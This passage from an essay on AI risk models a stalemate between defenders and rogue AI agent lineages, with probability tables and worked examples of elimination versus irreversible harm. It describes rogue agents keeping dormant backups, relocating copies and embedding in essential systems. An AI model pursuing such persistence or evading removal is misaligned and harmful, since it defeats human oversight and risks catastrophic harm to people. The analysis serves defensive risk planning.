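| Monthly chance of elimination | Within five years | Within ten years |
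|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 11% |
| 1% | 45% | 70% |
| 5% | 95% | 99.8% |

As with Van Valen's genera, a lineage that has survived for ten years is no safer than a new one if its monthly risk of being eliminated stays constant. A stalemate can last indefinitely only if that risk keeps falling fast enough. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by a twentieth of its value each month, perhaps because the lineage keeps finding better places for its backups, defenders have only about an 18% chance of ever eliminating the lineage.

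A lineage ends permanently when its last copy is lost, including any dormant backups. The defenders' race might still continue, because they could face other lineages. If ten lineages each had an independent 1% chance of elimination per month, the chance that all ten would be gone within five years would be less than one in 2,000. That chance would be higher if the lineages shared weaknesses, such as reliance on the same cloud host.

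Defenders are much harder to eliminate, because another company can replace one that goes bankrupt. But rogue agents could become so embedded in essential systems that people could never safely remove them. They could also do harm, such as killing large numbers of people, that defenders couldn't undo even by deleting the whole lineage the next day.

In *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, Li and Zhu (2025) argue that perfect security is neither achievable nor affordable, so defenders should design systems that can recover from attacks. Such recovery could sustain a stalemate through many successful attacks, but it would not help with irreversible losses.

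Either side could lose permanently while the race continues. Suppose that each month defenders have a 1% chance of eliminating all rogue agents for good, and the agents have a 0.2% chance of doing irreversible harm on a huge scale. One of these will almost certainly happen eventually, and the chance that the harm comes first is one in six, even if defenders win nearly every encounter until then. Doubling the chance of elimination to 2% would reduce this to one in eleven, as would halving the chance of irreversible harm to 0.1%.
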